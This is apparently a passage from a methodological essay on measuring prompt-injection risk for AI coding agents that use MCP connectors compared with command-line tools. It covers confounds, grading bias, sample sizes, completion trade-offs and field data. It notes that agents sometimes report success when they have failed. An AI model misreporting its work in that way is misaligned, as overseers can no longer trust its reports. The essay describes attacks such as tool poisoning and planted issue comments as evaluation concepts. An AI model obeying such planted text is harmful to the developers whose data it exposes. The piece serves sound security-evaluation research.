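*MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) notes that command-line tools grant their full capability by default, whereas an MCP connector exposes only the operations it declares. If a researcher gives the command-line tool the developer's full login and the connector a read-only token, the test measures the effect of the credentials more than that of the connection method. Giving both the same narrow token isolates the effect of the connection method. A separate run with each method's usual credentials would show what developers face in practice.

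Agents may also ignore the route they are supposed to use. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) compared the cost of MCP and command-line programs for a task on GitHub. In an early version of the experiment, the agent had GitHub's MCP server attached in 21 runs, but it used MCP alone in only six and did everything from the shell in another six. Telling the agent which route to use made little difference. Removing the credentials for the other route worked much better, although the agent still never used an MCP tool in two of the 17 MCP runs with recorded tool calls.

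A security test could make a tool integration look safer than it is if the agent never calls the poisoned server. The malicious text then never reaches the model, and a careless researcher would record a successful defence. Each run therefore needs a record of which tools the agent called and whether the attack reached the model.

The definition of a successful attack can also bias the comparison. In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) audited their own earlier experiment, which had seemed to show that certain attacks succeeded only when tool descriptions were poisoned. Their grading program could record such a success only in the poisoned condition, so it counted the same behaviour with clean descriptions as harmless. When they regraded the runs without information about the condition, 58 apparent attacks were found to be authorized, harmless work. Three transfers of protected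 data and one case of unauthorized forwarding remained.

A comparison of connected and standalone agents should measure outcomes that can happen with either agent, such as a planted secret leaving the machine. If the researcher counts any unexpected use of the issue tracker as a successful attack, an agent with no tracker can't fail. Attacks that require a tool server, such as tool poisoning, still belong in the study, but the researcher should report their results separately from those of attacks that both agents face.

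Ahmed and Abbas also found that their 10,200 recorded runs contained only 180 distinct requests. The models always gave the same answer to the same request, so the repetitions added no new evidence about how they behave.

Attacks on current models rarely succeed, so detecting small differences requires many attempts. A researcher needs about 2,300 independent attempts in each arm to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in attack success from 1 to 2 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Zhu and colleagues' 2,500 trials took 589 hours of agent running time. At that pace, four arms would take about 2,200 hours, which an AI company could easily manage. But successful attacks tend to cluster in a few situations, so the researcher would also need many different scenarios.

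### Why task completion matters

An agent that refuses to do anything is very hard to mislead. Security settings can have a milder version of the same effect, as two of Zhu and colleagues' results show:

| Setting turned on | Attack success before | Attack success after | Change in task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | −24.5 points |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | −34.0 points |

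Attack success alone is an incomplete measure, because it makes both read-only mode and blocking specific dangerous commands look excellent. Read-only mode prevented few attacks on these tasks, and because the agent couldn't edit files, its usefulness fell by a third. Blocking commands reduced attacks and slightly improved task completion.

An agent can also appear secure because it is bad at using tools. In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025), an attack succeeds only if the agent successfully uses the tools that the attack requires, so a later version that uses tools better may appear to have become less secure. The benchmark also provides a single score that balances useful work against security. This is convenient for ranking models, but a setup that is useful but insecure can score about the same as one that is secure but less useful, so the separate figures still matter.

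Measuring task completion is even more important when only one agent is connected to external tools, because developers add connections so that the agent can do more. If a task depends on an issue that the standalone agent can't read, the agent fails the task but also avoids any malicious comment in the issue. Pasting the issue into the request gives the agent the text it needs, but may leave out the comment that carries the attack. The fairest approach is to include some tasks that both agents can do unaided and report them separately from tasks that need the outside text.

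Researchers should check completion by looking at the result, because agents sometimes report success when they have failed. Alier Forment and colleagues inspected the repository after each run to see whether the branch, the edit and the proposed change were there. In their repeated runs, agents completed the task in 25 of 29 runs with MCP and 25 of 29 from the command line. Equal completion rates like these would make a difference in attack success much easier to interpret.

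### Three invented configurations

The choice of measure can change which setup looks most exposed. For example, three developers at the same company might set up their agents differently. The first agent uses only built-in tools, with an unrestricted shell and a saved administrator login for the customer database. The second has a read-only connection to one project's issues and a sandbox that blocks shell commands from reaching the network or stored logins. The third has the same sandbox but connects to the issue tracker, the company chat and one region's customer records, and can make changes in all three.

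All the numbers in this table are invented. The weighted count uses Iyer and Babu's scale, which gives 0 to tools that only read, 1 to tools that make reversible changes, and 4 to tools whose effects are irreversible or visible to outsiders.

| Measure | Built-in tools only | One read-only connection | Several broad connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools available | 8 | 12 | 40 |
| Tools that can change something | 3 | 3 | 12 |
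| Weighted count of tools | 6 | 3 | 24 |
| Sources of text that outsiders can write | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Private records within reach | 60,000 | 2,000 | 45,000 |

The setup with several broad connections is the most exposed on the first four measures, but the agent with no connections can reach the most private records because of the saved login. The agent with no connections has the fewest tools and sources of outside text, while the agent with one read-only connection has the lowest weighted count and can reach the fewest private records.

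The agent with no connections has a weighted count of 6: 1 point for each of two tools that make reversible changes, and 4 for the unrestricted shell. A tool that can only send a chat message also gets 4 points. If the shell were given more than 22 points, this agent would move from second place to first. Someone who thinks a shell is hundreds of times more dangerous than a chat tool could easily justify that weight, and nothing in the data would prove them wrong.

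Iyer and Babu say that the exact value of 4 isn't important to their method, which chooses the tools an agent sees at each step, because another setting can compensate for a different value. That doesn't apply when the total is used to rank setups. Their labels also required judgment. The two people who labelled the tools in their benchmark disagreed about some of them, such as whether creating a draft is low or medium risk, and settled each disagreement by choosing the higher label.

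The table also doesn't show that a read-only connection makes an agent safer. The connected agent has a lower weighted count and can reach fewer private records because it runs in a sandbox, which the first developer could also turn on. Compared with a sandboxed agent that has no connections, it has four more tools, one more source of outside text and 2,000 more private records within reach. Measuring this effect of connecting requires comparing agents with the same permissions.

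### What only field data can show

An inventory and an experiment can't show how often attackers target each kind of setup. That requires the number of users with each configuration, how many hours they use their agents, and how many incidents and near misses they have. The hours allow for differences in how heavily people use their agents:

incident rate = number of incidents ÷ hours of use

Near misses would include blocked tool calls, suspicious requests that a user refused, and secrets that a filter stopped from leaking. They are probably much more common than successful attacks, so counting them would reveal differences sooner. But the count also depends on how closely agents are monitored. A company that routes its agents through a shared MCP server may record more near misses because the server keeps better logs, and its incident reports could have the same bias.

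The companies that make coding agents are best placed to count users and hours, but Anthropic's published figures on approvals and skipped permission checks don't separate people with and without MCP servers. Services such as GitHub can see which tokens call their servers and what those tokens allow, but not what else is on the developer's laptop. Employers can see both for their own staff, but have little reason to publish incidents. Security companies such as Snyk publish more, but they usually report flaws rather than incidents per hour.

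Detailed data on attack attempts also exists, but it comes from tests. After Gray Swan's competition, Dziemian and colleagues gave AI companies the attacks on their own models, and the complete set to the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They published the testing software and 95 attacks that worked on a Qwen model but on none of the closed-source models. Withholding the rest makes sense because many might still work. The institutes could run the paired comparison with the withheld attacks and publish only the rates.

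AI companies could publish totals from field data for each configuration without revealing anyone's code or prompts. The most useful totals would cover the same developers before and after they connected their first tool server, since comparing different developers would mix the effect of connecting with differences in their work and habits. A developer might still add a server because of a new job with more sensitive data, so the records would also need to show whether the work had changed.
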